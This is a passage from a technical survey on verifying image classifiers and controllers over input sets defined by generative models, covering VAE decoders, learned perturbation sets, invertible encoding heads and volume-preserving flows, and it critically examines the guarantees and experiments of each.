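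The conclusion instead requires every real picture in the set to be exactly g(z) for some code z in Z. A decoder can be linear and one-to-one without meeting this condition. In the two-pixel example, g is linear and one-to-one on each half of the V, but the point (1, 0.4) lies off the V, and f outputs −0.1 there. If that point were a real input, the proof over codes would still be correct, but the network would fail on it in use. Counterexamples need the converse condition, that every decoded picture could really occur.

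SEVIN's decoder can't meet the premise exactly. Its eight input numbers can describe at most an eight-dimensional surface in a space of 5,120 dimensions. Noise in a real camera changes each pixel separately, which moves pictures off that surface.

Parameshwaran and Wang make a weaker assumption that could still be useful. They assume that the controller's output changes only slightly when a reconstruction replaces the original picture, and they aim for a change of about 1% of the output. Suppose this gap is at most 0.01 and negative outputs mean left. If a verifier proves that the output is at most −0.01 for every code in Z, then the controller's output is at most 0 for every real picture whose code lies in Z. SEVIN's safety property requires only that the output for a decoded picture be at most 0, which leaves no margin for the gap. Testing on sample pictures can estimate the gap but can't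 guarantee that it stays within the limit for all pictures.

Parameshwaran and Wang argue that a code between several left-turn codes must also represent a left turn, because the decoder is continuous. Continuity doesn't guarantee this. If the codes −1 and 1 are labelled with one action and 0 with another, the convex hull of −1 and 1 still contains 0. It is also unclear whose actions the labels record. The text describes them as the simulator's, but the formula that selects the pictures uses the controller's own output. Under the formula, if the controller turned left on a right-hand bend, that picture would be labelled a left turn, and the proof could not reveal the mistake.

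### Fewer inputs, more layers

Like a transformation with few parameters, a decoder with few latent dimensions lets a verifier split the input space into boxes. Cutting each of two dimensions into 16 pieces gives only 256 boxes, but the number grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. SEVIN's eight dimensions would give about 4.3 billion boxes, and the 512 dimensions of the drone decoders would give 16⁵¹², which is as hopeless as splitting on pixels.

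Parameshwaran and Wang found SEVIN roughly seven to eleven times as fast as ordinary verification on pixel ranges, even though the joined network had more layers. But the two methods proved their properties over different input sets, so the times don't show how long each would take to prove the same property over the same inputs.

Lines are the latent sets that need the least computation to verify. On any piece of the line where all earlier layers are linear, each neuron's input crosses zero at most once, unless it stays at zero. A layer of N neurons therefore cuts each piece into at most N + 1 smaller ones, and L layers produce at most (N + 1)ᴸ pieces. Yuan and colleagues similarly conclude that the computation needed for an exact proof falls from exponential in N to polynomial when the number of layers is fixed. A deep network can still produce an enormous number of pieces, so ApproxLine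 merges them into boxes.

The decoder's layers reduce these savings. Each of their neurons may be unstable, and loose bounds on the pixels further loosen the bounds in the network under test. In the two-pixel example, interval arithmetic gave x₂ an upper bound of 2, although x₂ never exceeds 1.

*Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications* (Hanspal and Lomuscio, 2023) measured the effect by putting three decoders in front of the same small network, which classifies the gender of CelebA faces. Each of the 100 queries followed a line between the codes of a face and its mirror image. FID is a common measure of how much generated pictures differ from real ones, and lower is better.

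| Decoder | Neurons to verify | FID | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided | Average time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 5,000 | 219 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 seconds |
| Deep | 27,000 | 107 | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 seconds |
| ResNet18 | 200,000 | 90 | 0 | 42 | 58 | – |

The verifier could not prove any queries within the 800-second limit when it used the most realistic decoder. It proved 61 with the tiny decoder, but these proofs cover the least realistic pictures. Some may have succeeded because the decoder produced too little variation. Hanspal and Lomuscio warn that if a decoder fails to reproduce a change, the network can appear insensitive to it.

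Their own method removes the decoder from the proof. They attach an invertible encoder to features inside the network and define Z in that encoder's output. The verifier then handles only the encoder's inverse and the network's last layers, while a separate decoder displays the counterexamples. On the same 100 pairs of faces, the method produced 88 to 99 proofs, with average times of at most 2.7 seconds. But the early layers of the network now help define the input set. If they discard a detail that matters, pictures that differ only in that detail have the same code, and the proof treats them as the same input.

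## Learning the variations of a single input

A generative model can also work locally, producing only variations of one real picture chosen by the user, such as the same street in snow or the same room under another lamp. The real picture supplies the label, as the centre of an epsilon ball does, so the model only has to learn which changes are realistic. As with epsilon balls, each real picture still needs its own proof.

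### A generator trained on pairs

*Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (Wong and Kolter, 2020) learns such sets from pairs of pictures (x, x̃), where x̃ is an altered version of x. The method needs examples of the alteration but no formula for it. In one data set, x is a CIFAR-10 photograph and x̃ is the same photograph after one of 12 corruptions, such as fog or motion blur. In another, the two pictures show the same scene under two of 25 lighting conditions.

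Their model is a conditional VAE made of three networks:

- The encoder sees both pictures and produces a cloud of codes describing the change from x to x̃.
- The prior network sees only x and predicts where such codes will lie, as a cloud with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x).
- The decoder g takes x and a code and tries to produce x̃.

Training rewards accurate reconstructions and penalises differences between the encoder's cloud and the prior network's. Afterwards the user no longer needs x̃, and the learned set is

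S(x) = { g(μ(x) + σ(x)·u, x) : ‖u‖₂ ≤ r },

where ‖u‖₂ is the straight-line length of u and r is the latent radius. Because the decoder receives x itself, it only has to model the change, and Wong and Kolter report none of the blur that is typical of VAEs.

To choose r, they encode pairs held back from training and take the smallest radius that contains the centres of all the clouds. This gives 28 for the corruptions and 17 for the lighting changes. They prefer to err towards a larger set, because one that is too small would understate what an attacker can do.

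### Two criteria for a learned set

Wong and Kolter propose two ways to judge S(x) against a real pair. The first, the necessary subset property, requires S(x) to contain a close copy of the altered picture:

there is an x′ in S(x) with d(x′, x̃) ≤ η,

where d measures the difference between two pictures and η is the permitted error. This limits missing inputs, but a set containing every possible picture would satisfy it with no error at all. The second criterion, sufficient likelihood, penalises such a set. It draws u at random from a bell curve cut off at radius r and requires the altered picture to be probable on average:

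E over u of [ p(x̃ | u, x) ] ≥ a chosen threshold.

If most codes decode to junk, few of them make x̃ probable and the average is low.

Two theorems connect these criteria to the training of the VAE. They assume that training has reached certain limits on the pair in question. The average squared reconstruction error over the encoder's cloud must be at most A, and the KL divergence between the two clouds must be at most ½(K₁ + … + K_k), where k is the number of latent dimensions and ½Kᵢ limits the divergence in dimension i. Let r₀ be the radius of the ball that holds a share 1 − α of a k-dimensional bell curve. The first theorem states that the set with latent radius

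r = B·r₀ + √(K₁ + … + K_k)

contains a picture whose squared distance from x̃ is at most A/(1 − α). The factor B depends on the Kᵢ and approaches 1 as they approach zero.

Some code in the central part of the encoder's cloud must have an error of at most A/(1 − α), because otherwise that part alone would push the average above A. The rest of the proof bounds how far this code can be from the centre of the prior network's cloud, which may have a different position and width. With eight latent dimensions and α = 0.5, r₀ is about 2.7. If the two clouds coincide, a ball of that radius contains a picture with a squared error of at most 2A.

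By the second theorem, the average squared error over random draws from the set is at most H·A/(1 − α). The factor H grows exponentially with the Kᵢ, so this bound is much weaker unless the clouds nearly coincide.

Neither theorem guarantees that the limits hold for a new pair, so Wong and Kolter measured the errors on test pictures. For the corruptions, the closest member they could find in S(x) had a mean squared error of 0.005 per pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, that is a typical difference of √0.005 ≈ 0.07, or 18/255. This is more than twice the largest radius in the certified-training experiments described earlier. A proof over S(x) therefore covers an approximation of the foggy photograph, and the network could still fail on the photograph itself.

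The theorems also don't limit the error on the worst member of the set. Wong and Kolter illustrate this with an error function that is zero except for a narrow spike. A spike 100 units high and 0.0002 wide contributes less than 0.01 to the average. Random sampling would almost never find it, but a verifier searches for such places. It could return a counterexample that looks nothing like a realistic variation.

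### Certificates for part of the set

Wong and Kolter obtained guarantees using randomized smoothing, the voting method described earlier, but added the noise to the code instead of the pixels. Each guarantee has a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

On the CIFAR-10 corruptions, the network trained with the most noise was certified correct on 39.4% of test pictures at r = 3.9 and on none at r = 10.2. Half of the corruptions' codes lie within the smaller radius and three quarters within the larger one. Each type of corruption occupies its own range of distances, so the half within the smaller radius isn't a random sample. A radius of 5 includes all the defocus blur, motion blur and JPEG compression but leaves out fog, frost and snow, which means the certificates at 3.9 provide little evidence of how the network handles bad weather.

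For lighting, the task was to label each pixel with its material, such as fabric or plastic. At r = 7.35, which again contains half of the codes, 12.4% of pixels had labels that were both correct and certified. At the full radius of 17, a search for the worst lighting produced shadows so dark that even a person might not be able to name the material in the hidden parts of the scene.

The learned sets were more useful for training. Under an ordinary attack on the codes at r = 10.2, a network trained directly on the corrupted pictures had 17.8% accuracy, while one trained against attacks within the learned set had 55.6%. These figures measure only how well the networks withstood one attack.

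### Verifying through a sigmoid decoder

Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, wanted proofs that hold with certainty for an ordinary classifier. They took over Wong and Kolter's sets and joined the decoder to the classifier f:

h(u) = f( g(μ(x) + σ(x)·u, x) ).

Since x is fixed, only the code u can vary, and their codes have just eight numbers.

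The obstacle is the decoder's last layer. Image generators commonly end in a sigmoid for each pixel, s(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), which keeps its value between 0 and 1, so an MNIST decoder has 784 of them. A verifier can split a ReLU into two linear cases, but no finite number of cases makes a sigmoid linear, because it is curved everywhere. Existing verifiers enclosed the curve between straight lines once and could not tighten the resulting bounds if they were too loose.

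Wu and colleagues tighten the enclosure only where the proof needs it, a technique called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. Their program repeats three steps:

1. Replace each sigmoid with a region between straight lines and run a verifier. If the verifier finds no counterexample, the property also holds for the real network.
2. Otherwise, check whether the counterexample uses impossible values, with some sigmoid's output off its curve. If every output is on its curve, the counterexample is real.
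3. If some are off, add a bent line for those sigmoids that excludes the impossible values, and try again.

Suppose a sigmoid's input v lies between 0 and 4, so its output rises from 0.5 to 0.982. The lower bound is the straight line between these endpoints. At v = 2 the line is at 0.741, while the sigmoid's true value is 0.881. If the verifier returns a counterexample with v = 2 and an output of 0.741, the program replaces the line with a bent one, made of two segments that meet on the curve at (2, 0.881). This rules out the old counterexample and adds only one case split for that sigmoid. The program adds at most 30 bent lines in the first round and doubles the limit each round. Adding them to every sigmoid at the start gave worse results.

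For the smallest pair of networks tested on sheared digits, linear bounds alone proved robustness up to an average latent radius of 0.104. Branch and bound on the ReLUs raised this to 0.139, and refinement raised it to 0.157. The average time at the largest proved radius rose from 7.8 seconds with branch and bound to 84 seconds with refinement.

Wu and colleagues then tested an ordinary classifier on 100 correctly classified pictures for each type of change, with a limit of 20 minutes per proof:

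| Data set and change | Proved at r = 0.1 | Proved at r = 0.2 | Proved at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST, blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST, scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The rows are hard to compare because the radius is measured in standard deviations of a learned code, so a radius of 0.1 may allow a much larger change in one row than in another. The remaining pictures also include those on which the verifier ran out of time.

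All three radii are small compared with the spread of the codes. If the eight coordinates are independent and normally distributed, the chance that all of them lie within 0.5 standard deviations of the centre is 0.383⁸, or about 0.05%. Some coordinates may have no effect on the picture, in which case the sets would cover more of the variation than 0.05%. But even if a single coordinate controlled the shear, a radius of 0.1 would cover only 8% of the shears and a radius of 0.5 only 38%.

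The sets are also centred on the average change rather than the original picture. The training digits had shear strengths between 0.2 and 1.0, so a small set around the average shear probably leaves out the upright digit.

A second experiment compared training methods on the first 500 digits that each network classified correctly. At r = 0.1, the verifier proved robustness to shear for 62.4% of them with ordinary training, 73.8% with training against attacks on individual pixels and 86.6% with training designed for this kind of change. A network trained with a fourth method classified 79% of randomly sheared digits correctly, close to the pixel-attack network's 80%, but the verifier proved robustness for only 37.0% of its digits. Accuracy on random variations therefore poorly predicted how many proofs would succeed.

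Despite the paper's title, a program produced all of these changes, including the fog. The methods in Section 4 could describe a shear directly, with one parameter and no learned model. The experiments show that a verifier can handle such decoders, but they don't test whether a decoder can learn how real weather changes an image. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as good as the generative model, and want people to inspect both the variations and the counterexamples. A counterexample that looks like a valid digit points to a fault in the classifier, while a distorted one suggests that the generator needs more training data.

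The team behind Marabou, the verifier used in these experiments, turned the shear problem into a benchmark, which was part of *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023). In 2026 it had 72 queries, with an average time limit of five minutes. Ladner and colleagues list it with 792 inputs, which matches 784 pixels plus a code of eight numbers. Each query fixes the picture, so a verifier that detects this only has to search over the code.

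### Unit tests along one latent dimension

The verifier can avoid the decoder's pixels if the classifier takes the code as its input. *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* (Bharadhwaj, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a system built this way, called AuditAI. An encoder e turns a picture into a code, which goes both to a generator and to the layers f_d that predict the class. The classifier is f(x) = f_d(e(x)), so the verifier only has to analyse f_d.

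Each property is a "unit test" for one meaningful change, such as the angle of a face. The user finds the latent dimension i that controls this change and lets only that coordinate vary:

Z = { z : |zᵢ − e(x)ᵢ| ≤ ε, and zⱼ = e(x)ⱼ for every other j }.

Some changes need a group of dimensions instead of one. During training, AuditAI sums penalties for wrong answers, a poor generative model and loose bounds on f_d over Z. The last penalty makes the proofs easier, as in certified training on epsilon balls.

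The verified error is the share of test pictures for which the program can't prove that the classifier gives the right answer throughout Z. When the pose varied, a classifier that detects glasses on faces had a verified error of 1% at ε = 0.5, 20% at ε = 1 and 48% at ε = 2. For a classifier that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, the verified error was 2%, 12% and 43% at the same values of ε.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues used people to decide how large ε could reasonably be. Workers saw a real X-ray next to a generated one and guessed which was real. They were right about half the time for ε up to 1, as expected from guessing, but more than 70% of the time from ε = 4. The researchers conclude that results for such large values shouldn't count. The workers did not judge whether the X-rays showed pneumonia. An existing pneumonia detector's output matched the intended label for 85% of generated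 pictures at ε = 0.5 and 75% at ε = 2, so some labels may be wrong even where the pictures look convincing.

After the proofs, AuditAI gives the user one permitted range for each tested coordinate. The lower end is the average of the lower ends proved for the individual training pictures, minus one standard deviation, and the upper end is the average of the upper ends, plus one standard deviation. A new picture passes if its coordinate falls inside the range.

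That range can include values that no proof covers. Suppose two training pictures have pose codes 0 and 4, and the program proves the property within 1 of each, from −1 to 1 and from 3 to 5. The lower ends average 1 and the upper ends average 3, both with a standard deviation of 2. The formula's range therefore runs from −1 to 5 and includes 2, which lies in neither proved range. Even a new picture with a pose code of 0 may differ from the training picture in its other coordinates, which the proof held fixed.

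In one experiment, Bharadhwaj and colleagues changed the brightness of real pixels in pictures of towers. Of 1,000 pictures that had passed the brightness test at ε = 0.5, they counted 96 as open to attack, and they present this as evidence that the guarantees mostly carry over to pixels. The true number may be lower, because their method relied on loose bounds and may have counted some safe pictures as vulnerable. But any successful attack would be a brightness change outside the verified set, for example because it also moved other coordinates of the code.

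### An encoder that runs backwards

Hanspal and Lomuscio add the invertible encoder described in the previous section to an existing classifier. They cut the classifier into two parts, N(x) = T(φ(x)), where φ computes a list of features from the picture and T turns the features into an answer. The encoder, or encoding head, E turns the features into the picture's code:

e(x) = E(φ(x)).

A decoder is trained together with the head, but only to display codes as pictures. The verifier checks T(E⁻¹(z)) for every code z in the latent set Z.

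This is enough because E is invertible. If a picture x has the code z, its features are φ(x) = E⁻¹(z), so N(x) = T(E⁻¹(z)). A proof over Z therefore covers every real picture whose code lies in Z, with no reconstruction error.

Suppose φ produces two features, a and b, and the head computes z₁ = a + b and z₂ = a − b. The head's inverse is a = (z₁ + z₂)/2 and b = (z₁ − z₂)/2. If T computes 2a + b − 4, this equals (3z₁ + z₂)/2 − 4 in terms of the code. For z₁ between 4 and 6 and z₂ between 0 and 2, the smallest value is (12 + 0)/2 − 4 = 2. The output is therefore positive for every picture whose code lies in this box, regardless of the picture's size or the number of layers in φ.

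The head must have as many outputs as there are features, or it can't be inverted. In the experiments, a single linear layer was usually enough. Hanspal and Lomuscio check its singular values, which measure how much the layer stretches or squeezes each direction, because a direction squeezed almost to nothing can't be recovered accurately.

They define three kinds of latent set:

| Set | Formula | Meaning |
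|---|---|---|
| Segment | e(x₁) + α(e(x₂) − e(x₁)), 0 ≤ α ≤ 1 | Changes between two pictures, such as a turning head |
| Axis | max(l, e(x)ᵢ − ε) ≤ zᵢ ≤ min(e(x)ᵢ + ε, u), for chosen i | One named change, within the usual limits l and u of that coordinate |
| Region | ‖z − e(x)‖∞ ≤ ε | Any small change to the code |

The paper's formula for a Segment gives α a separate value in each latent dimension. Taken literally, this defines a box with the two latent codes at opposite corners, though the text describes a path between them. For Axis sets, the chosen coordinates are trained on labelled changes, so that moving a coordinate from 0 to 1 might apply a full rotation or add a pair of glasses.

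For many inputs, the classifier was provably stable over almost the entire range of a coordinate trained this way. The provable ranges were much smaller for untrained coordinates, partly because moving along them could change the object's class. Region sets were the hardest to verify. With 32 latent dimensions, the largest radius at which the verifier proved anything was 0.01, and fewer than 10% of the queries succeeded there. A Region allows every coordinate to change at once, as Wong and Kolter's ball does, so the method's good results come from much more restricted sets, in which only one coordinate varies.

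### Speed and counterexamples

The time savings on Segments are large. For a classifier of 128-by-128-pixel faces with 72,000 ReLUs, Hanspal and Lomuscio compared their method with three decoders placed in front of the network, using 100 pairs of pictures:

| Method | Activations in the proof | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided | Average time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny decoder | 86,000 | 59 | 41 | 0 | 32.8 seconds |
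| Deep decoder | 100,000 | 66 | 22 | 12 | 35.3 seconds |
| ResNet18 decoder | 475,000 | 0 | 21 | 79 | – |
| Invertible head, 64 dimensions | 64 | 95 | 5 | 0 | 0.4 seconds |
| Invertible head, 192 dimensions | 256 | 96 | 4 | 0 | 0.8 seconds |
| Invertible head, 392 dimensions | 648 | 96 | 4 | 0 | 1.9 seconds |

The verifier skips the layers with the most neurons, which explains most of the difference. For ResNet18 classifiers of faces, traffic signs and three-dimensional objects, it proved 92 to 96 of 100 queries in an average of 1.9 to 4.7 seconds. The higher number of proofs is harder to interpret than the speed, because each method turns a pair of photographs into a different set of inputs. Some of the 41 counterexamples with the tiny decoder may be due to the poor pictures it produces.

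Hanspal and Lomuscio also claim better recall, meaning that their verifier misses fewer counterexamples. They compare it with a gradient search, which follows the network's slope towards a wrong answer and can miss one that exists. On smaller faces with 192 latent dimensions, a search of 2,000 steps reduced the classifier's accuracy to 87%, while the verifier confirmed only 81%. Because the verifier left no query undecided, the gap suggests that the search missed some failures. A complete verifier with enough time would also find any counterexample among the inputs a decoder generates, so better recall isn't an advantage over decoders in general.

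A counterexample found this way is a code, and the picture decoded from it may not make the full network fail. On faces, only 34% of the decoded pictures made it fail, compared with 85% on traffic signs and 70% on clothing. A gradient search starting from the verifier's code raised these shares to 100%, 92% and 96%. It typically needed 3 to 11 steps, whereas a search from scratch needed 150 to 385. Without a picture that makes the full network fail, nobody can tell whether the failure could occur, because some codes in Z may correspond to features that no picture produces.

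The user also has to decide where to cut the network. Late layers may have discarded details that the decoder needs to rebuild the picture, such as the background behind a traffic sign. Cutting earlier keeps those details but gives the verifier more dimensions and layers to handle. If no cut works, the user may have to retrain the classifier together with the decoder.

### Using the network to define its own test

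Hanspal and Lomuscio anticipate the objection that the network helps define the set on which they test it. They reply that φ and E together can count as an independent encoder, with E⁻¹ replacing a decoder followed by φ and taking less computation. Seen this way, their method has the same structure as putting a decoder in front of the network. They also argue that it is not a problem if φ gives several pictures the same code. Since E is invertible, those pictures have the same features, so the network must give them the same answer.

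This answers the objection for stability but not for correctness. Suppose φ produces the same features for a picture of a 3 and for an altered version that people read as a 5, like the altered images of Tramèr and colleagues. The two pictures share a code, and the proof correctly shows that they receive the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. The decoder displays only one picture per code, so a person inspecting the set might see the 3 and never the 5.

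The set also depends on φ, so if a developer retrains the early layers, the same photograph and ε define a different set of images. Two networks that each pass 95 of 100 queries have therefore been verified on different sets, and their scores don't show which is more robust. An epsilon ball, or a decoder trained separately and then kept fixed, gives both networks the same inputs.

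## Sets that hold a stated share of the data

A proof over a latent set is more useful if the user knows what share of real inputs the set contains. A VAE seems to provide this number. With two latent dimensions, 90% of the codes drawn from the standard normal distribution lie within 2.15 of the origin, so 90% of the decoder's generated pictures come from this ball.

The share of real pictures can be very different. Training only pushes their codes towards the bell curve, and a real picture whose code lies in the ball usually differs from its reconstruction, so the picture itself isn't in the decoded set. The ball also doesn't reliably select the most typical pictures because, as Abu Zaid and colleagues point out, VAEs aren't generally designed to put common pictures near the centre of latent space and rare ones near the edge.

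A flow model has no reconstruction error because its network F is invertible. A real picture therefore lies in the decoded set F(Z) exactly when its code lies in Z, so we can estimate the share of real pictures that lie in F(Z) by encoding a sample of them and counting the codes that fall in Z. If the codes of real pictures follow the flow's base distribution (the simple distribution on its latent space), we can also calculate this share in advance.

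### Why the determinant should be constant

Every flow preserves probability, but some flows don't map the densest codes to the densest pictures. Suppose pictures and codes are single numbers, and the codes have density ½e^(−|z|). Let F(z) = z for negative codes and F(z) = 4z for positive ones. The code 0.5 has density 0.303, but F stretches the space around it fourfold, so its picture has density 0.303/4 = 0.076. The code −1 has density 0.184, and so does its picture. The codes with |z| ≤ 0.7 hold about half of the probability. They include 0.5 but not −1, even though the picture of −1 has higher density, so the decoded set isn't a density level set.

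VeriFlow, the flow that Abu Zaid and colleagues designed for verification, avoids this by stretching space equally everywhere. The determinant in the change-of-variables formula is then a constant c, and

p(x) = c · p_B(F⁻¹(x)).

A picture has density above t exactly when its code has density above t/c, so F maps each density level set of the base distribution to a density level set of the pictures. A level set is the smallest set, by volume, that holds its share of the probability. *OneFlow* (2020), which uses flows to detect anomalies, shows that a constant determinant also gives the exact volume of the decoded set, which is the volume of the latent ball times the constant stretching factor.

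VeriFlow gets its constant determinant from additive coupling layers. Such a layer splits the numbers into two groups, leaves the first group unchanged and adds a function of it to the second:

y₁ = x₁, y₂ = x₂ + m(x₁).

Subtracting m(y₁) from y₂ undoes the layer, however complicated m is. The layer's Jacobian determinant is 1, so it preserves volume. If m is a ReLU network, the layer is piecewise affine: on each of finitely many regions, it is linear apart from a constant shift. A verifier can therefore treat it like any other ReLU network.

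VeriFlow mixes the numbers between coupling layers with invertible matrices, which also have constant determinants. A full matrix for an MNIST image would have 784² = 614,656 entries, so VeriFlow applies one small matrix at every pixel position. The last matrix sets the overall scale.

### A diamond in latent space

Flows usually start from a bell curve, whose level sets are round balls. Linear inequalities can't describe a round ball exactly, but they can describe the level sets of the Laplace distribution. In two dimensions, its density is

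p_B(z) = ¼ · e^(−|z₁| − |z₂|).

The density depends only on |z₁| + |z₂|, called the 1-norm, and falls as this sum grows. Each level set is therefore a diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ r. Integrating the density over the diamond gives its probability:

P(|z₁| + |z₂| ≤ r) = 1 − (1 + r)e^(−r).

Setting this to 0.9 gives r = 3.89, so the 90% set is |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 3.89.

Suppose F is the single coupling layer F(z) = (z₁, z₂ + max(0, z₁)). The point (3, 3) has the code (3, 0), whose 1-norm is 3, so it belongs to the decoded 90% set. The point (3, −1) has the code (3, −4), whose 1-norm is 7, so it lies outside the set. The layer bends the diamond to follow the data, but the verifier's input set is still the original, straight-sided diamond of codes.

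The diamond has four sides, one for each choice of signs in ±z₁ ± z₂ ≤ 3.89. In d dimensions there are 2ᵈ choices, or about 10²³⁶ for an MNIST picture. Adding one auxiliary variable aᵢ per dimension avoids writing them all out:

aᵢ ≥ zᵢ and aᵢ ≥ −zᵢ for every i, and a₁ + … + a_d ≤ r.

The first two conditions force aᵢ to be at least |zᵢ|, so the 1-norm is at most r. Conversely, any code in the diamond satisfies the conditions with aᵢ = |zᵢ|. There are now 2d + 1 inequalities, or 1,569 for MNIST.

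High dimensions create another problem, which Abu Zaid and colleagues discuss in an earlier version of their paper. Verifiers tend to return counterexamples from extreme points of the set, such as the corners of the diamond. For a Laplace distribution in 100 dimensions, even the set that holds the densest 1% has a radius of about 78. At a corner, one coordinate is about 78 and the rest are zero, whereas the largest coordinate of a typical code is about 5. The flow was trained on almost nothing like the corner, so the decoded picture may not look like a real digit.

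To reduce this effect, they drew the 1-norm from a log-normal distribution with parameters 1 and 0.5, whatever the number of dimensions. The corners of the 1% set are then about 6 times as far out as a typical code's largest coordinate, instead of 15 times. The density now drops to zero at the centre, so the level sets have a hole there, but in 100 dimensions the hole is small enough to ignore.

The sets can also consist of atypical inputs. Abu Zaid and colleagues used the tail of the distribution, leaving out the densest 90% and the rarest 1%, and required the classifier to have low confidence there. In two dimensions with a Laplace base, this is the band 3.89 < |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 6.64. The verifier returned oddly shaped digits that the classifier recognised with too much confidence, whereas without the flow it returned noise.

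### The MNIST experiment

For the main experiment, Abu Zaid and colleagues trained a flow with one coupling block on MNIST zeros at the full 28 by 28 pixels. The classifier was a two-layer ReLU network with 91% test accuracy. They kept it small so that the running times would mostly reflect the flow. The property was a form of global robustness limited to the neighbourhood of decoded pictures:

for all x in F(Z) and all x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε: class(x) = class(x′).

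If Z is a level set with probability q, a proof covers a share q of the zeros. Abu Zaid and colleagues write 1 − q at one point, but their own definition gives q.

The verifier Marabou proved the property for ε = 0.001 in 3.7 seconds. They compared this with ordinary local robustness proofs around single pictures, and did the same for counterexamples with ε = 0.1:

| Task | Verifier for single pictures | Single runs that take as long as one joint run |
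|---|---|---|
| Proof, ε = 0.001 | Marabou | about 170 |
| Proof, ε = 0.001 | α,β-CROWN | about 160 |
| Counterexample, ε = 0.1 | Marabou | about 23 |
| Counterexample, ε = 0.1 | α,β-CROWN | about 7 |

MNIST has around 1,000 test pictures per digit, so Abu Zaid and colleagues suggest that the joint proof could take no more work than separate proofs for a fifth of them.

However, the proof didn't cover the intended set. Marabou behaved erratically when the property involved several networks, so the experiment used a small box near the centre of the level set, containing less than 1% of it. The pictures for the single proofs also came from this box instead of the test set. If the 1% refers to probability, the box would contain fewer than 10 of the 1,000 test zeros. The experiment therefore shows that a joint proof can replace about 160 proofs around generated pictures, but it doesn't show this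 for real ones.

The property is also much harder to satisfy on the full set. The box is connected and F is continuous, so by the same step-by-step argument as for global robustness, the proof implies that the classifier gives every picture in the box the same class. To extend the proof to 90% of the zeros, the classifier would have to give the same class to all of them and to every spurious picture in the set.

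Larger sets may also take far longer to verify. In their earlier experiments on 10-by-10 digits, Abu Zaid and colleagues gradually enlarged the set until Marabou reached its 200-second limit. ERAN, a verifier based on bound propagation, handled the same set in 20 milliseconds. ERAN may be better suited to proofs over large sets, but it can't return counterexamples.

### Checking the stated share

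The calculated share is correct only if the codes of real pictures follow the base distribution. Abu Zaid and colleagues tested this in two parts. First, they compared the share of real codes with a 1-norm within each radius to the share expected under the base distribution. For zeros, the largest gap was 0.0375, so a set that should hold 90% of the zeros would hold between 86% and 94% of the sample. A gap this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.152). The other digits gave similar results, though not all of them passed the test.

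If the gap is moderate, the user can recalibrate by choosing the radius from data. For example, the user can sort 1,000 encoded pictures from smallest to largest 1-norm and use the 1-norm of the 900th as the radius of a 90% set. A proof over this set covers at least those 900 pictures and infinitely many variations of them, so it establishes more than a test on the 900 pictures would.

The base distribution requires the codes to point equally in all directions, and the second part, the radiality test, found that they don't. Positive and negative values were balanced in only about half of the 784 dimensions, and a test on the sizes of the coordinates gave a p-value of practically zero.

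If all the real codes in the two-dimensional example lay in the right half of the diamond but had the correct 1-norms, the diamond of radius 3.89 would still contain the stated 90% of them. But its left half would decode to pictures that never occur. Abu Zaid and colleagues therefore conclude that their sets contain the true level sets very well but probably also include spurious inputs.

The tests support the claim about spurious inputs better than the claim about the true level sets. Correct 1-norms show that the set contains 90% of real zeros, but not that they are the densest 90%. For a proof, the share matters more than which zeros the set contains.

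Some of the mismatch may come from the constant determinant. In one dimension, a flow with a constant determinant can only shift, stretch or mirror the base distribution. In more dimensions it can also bend space, but *On the Universality of Volume-Preserving and Coupling-Based Normalizing Flows* (Draxler, Wahl and colleagues, 2024) proves that such flows still can't approximate every distribution. The learned density also has as many peaks as the base density. If the data form two separate clusters, such as sevens with and without a crossbar, a flow with a single-peaked base leaves a thin bridge of fairly high density between them. A level set may include spurious inputs from this bridge.

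Draxler and colleagues propose learning the distribution of the codes' distances from the origin and using a base with several peaks. VeriFlow can already learn the distribution of these distances. A base with several peaks could remove the bridges, but its level sets would no longer be single diamonds.

### When unfamiliar pictures count as likely

A more general objection to density models of every kind is that they may assign higher density to unfamiliar data than to data like their training set. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, then measured the density it assigned to SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and house numbers 2.389, where a lower figure means a higher density. Over the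 3,072 values in each picture, the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits. A flow trained on FashionMNIST clothing likewise assigned higher density to MNIST digits, and VAEs and another type of generative model gave similar results.

A level set that holds 99% of the CIFAR-10 photographs would therefore also contain pictures of house numbers and plain single-colour pictures, which had the highest density of all. Both kinds of picture would be spurious inputs.

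Nalisnick and colleagues found the same effect in flows with a constant determinant, the kind that VeriFlow uses. They attribute it to the spread of the pixel values. Images of house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less, so they "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 distribution. For a one-dimensional example, if a bell curve with variance 4 fits its training data perfectly, the average log-density of data with the same mean and variance v is −v/8 plus a constant. Leaving out the constant, this is −0.5 for the training data and −0.125 for data with variance 1, so the unfamiliar data have the higher average log-density. The explanation also fits the reverse experiment, in which a flow trained on house numbers did not assign higher densities to CIFAR-10 photographs.

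According to their approximation, a Laplace base would not help. The approximation does not cover VeriFlow's log-normal base, but for a given F, any base whose density decreases as the 1-norm increases ranks pictures in the same order. If a house number's code has a smaller 1-norm than a photograph's, every level set that contains the photograph also contains the house number.

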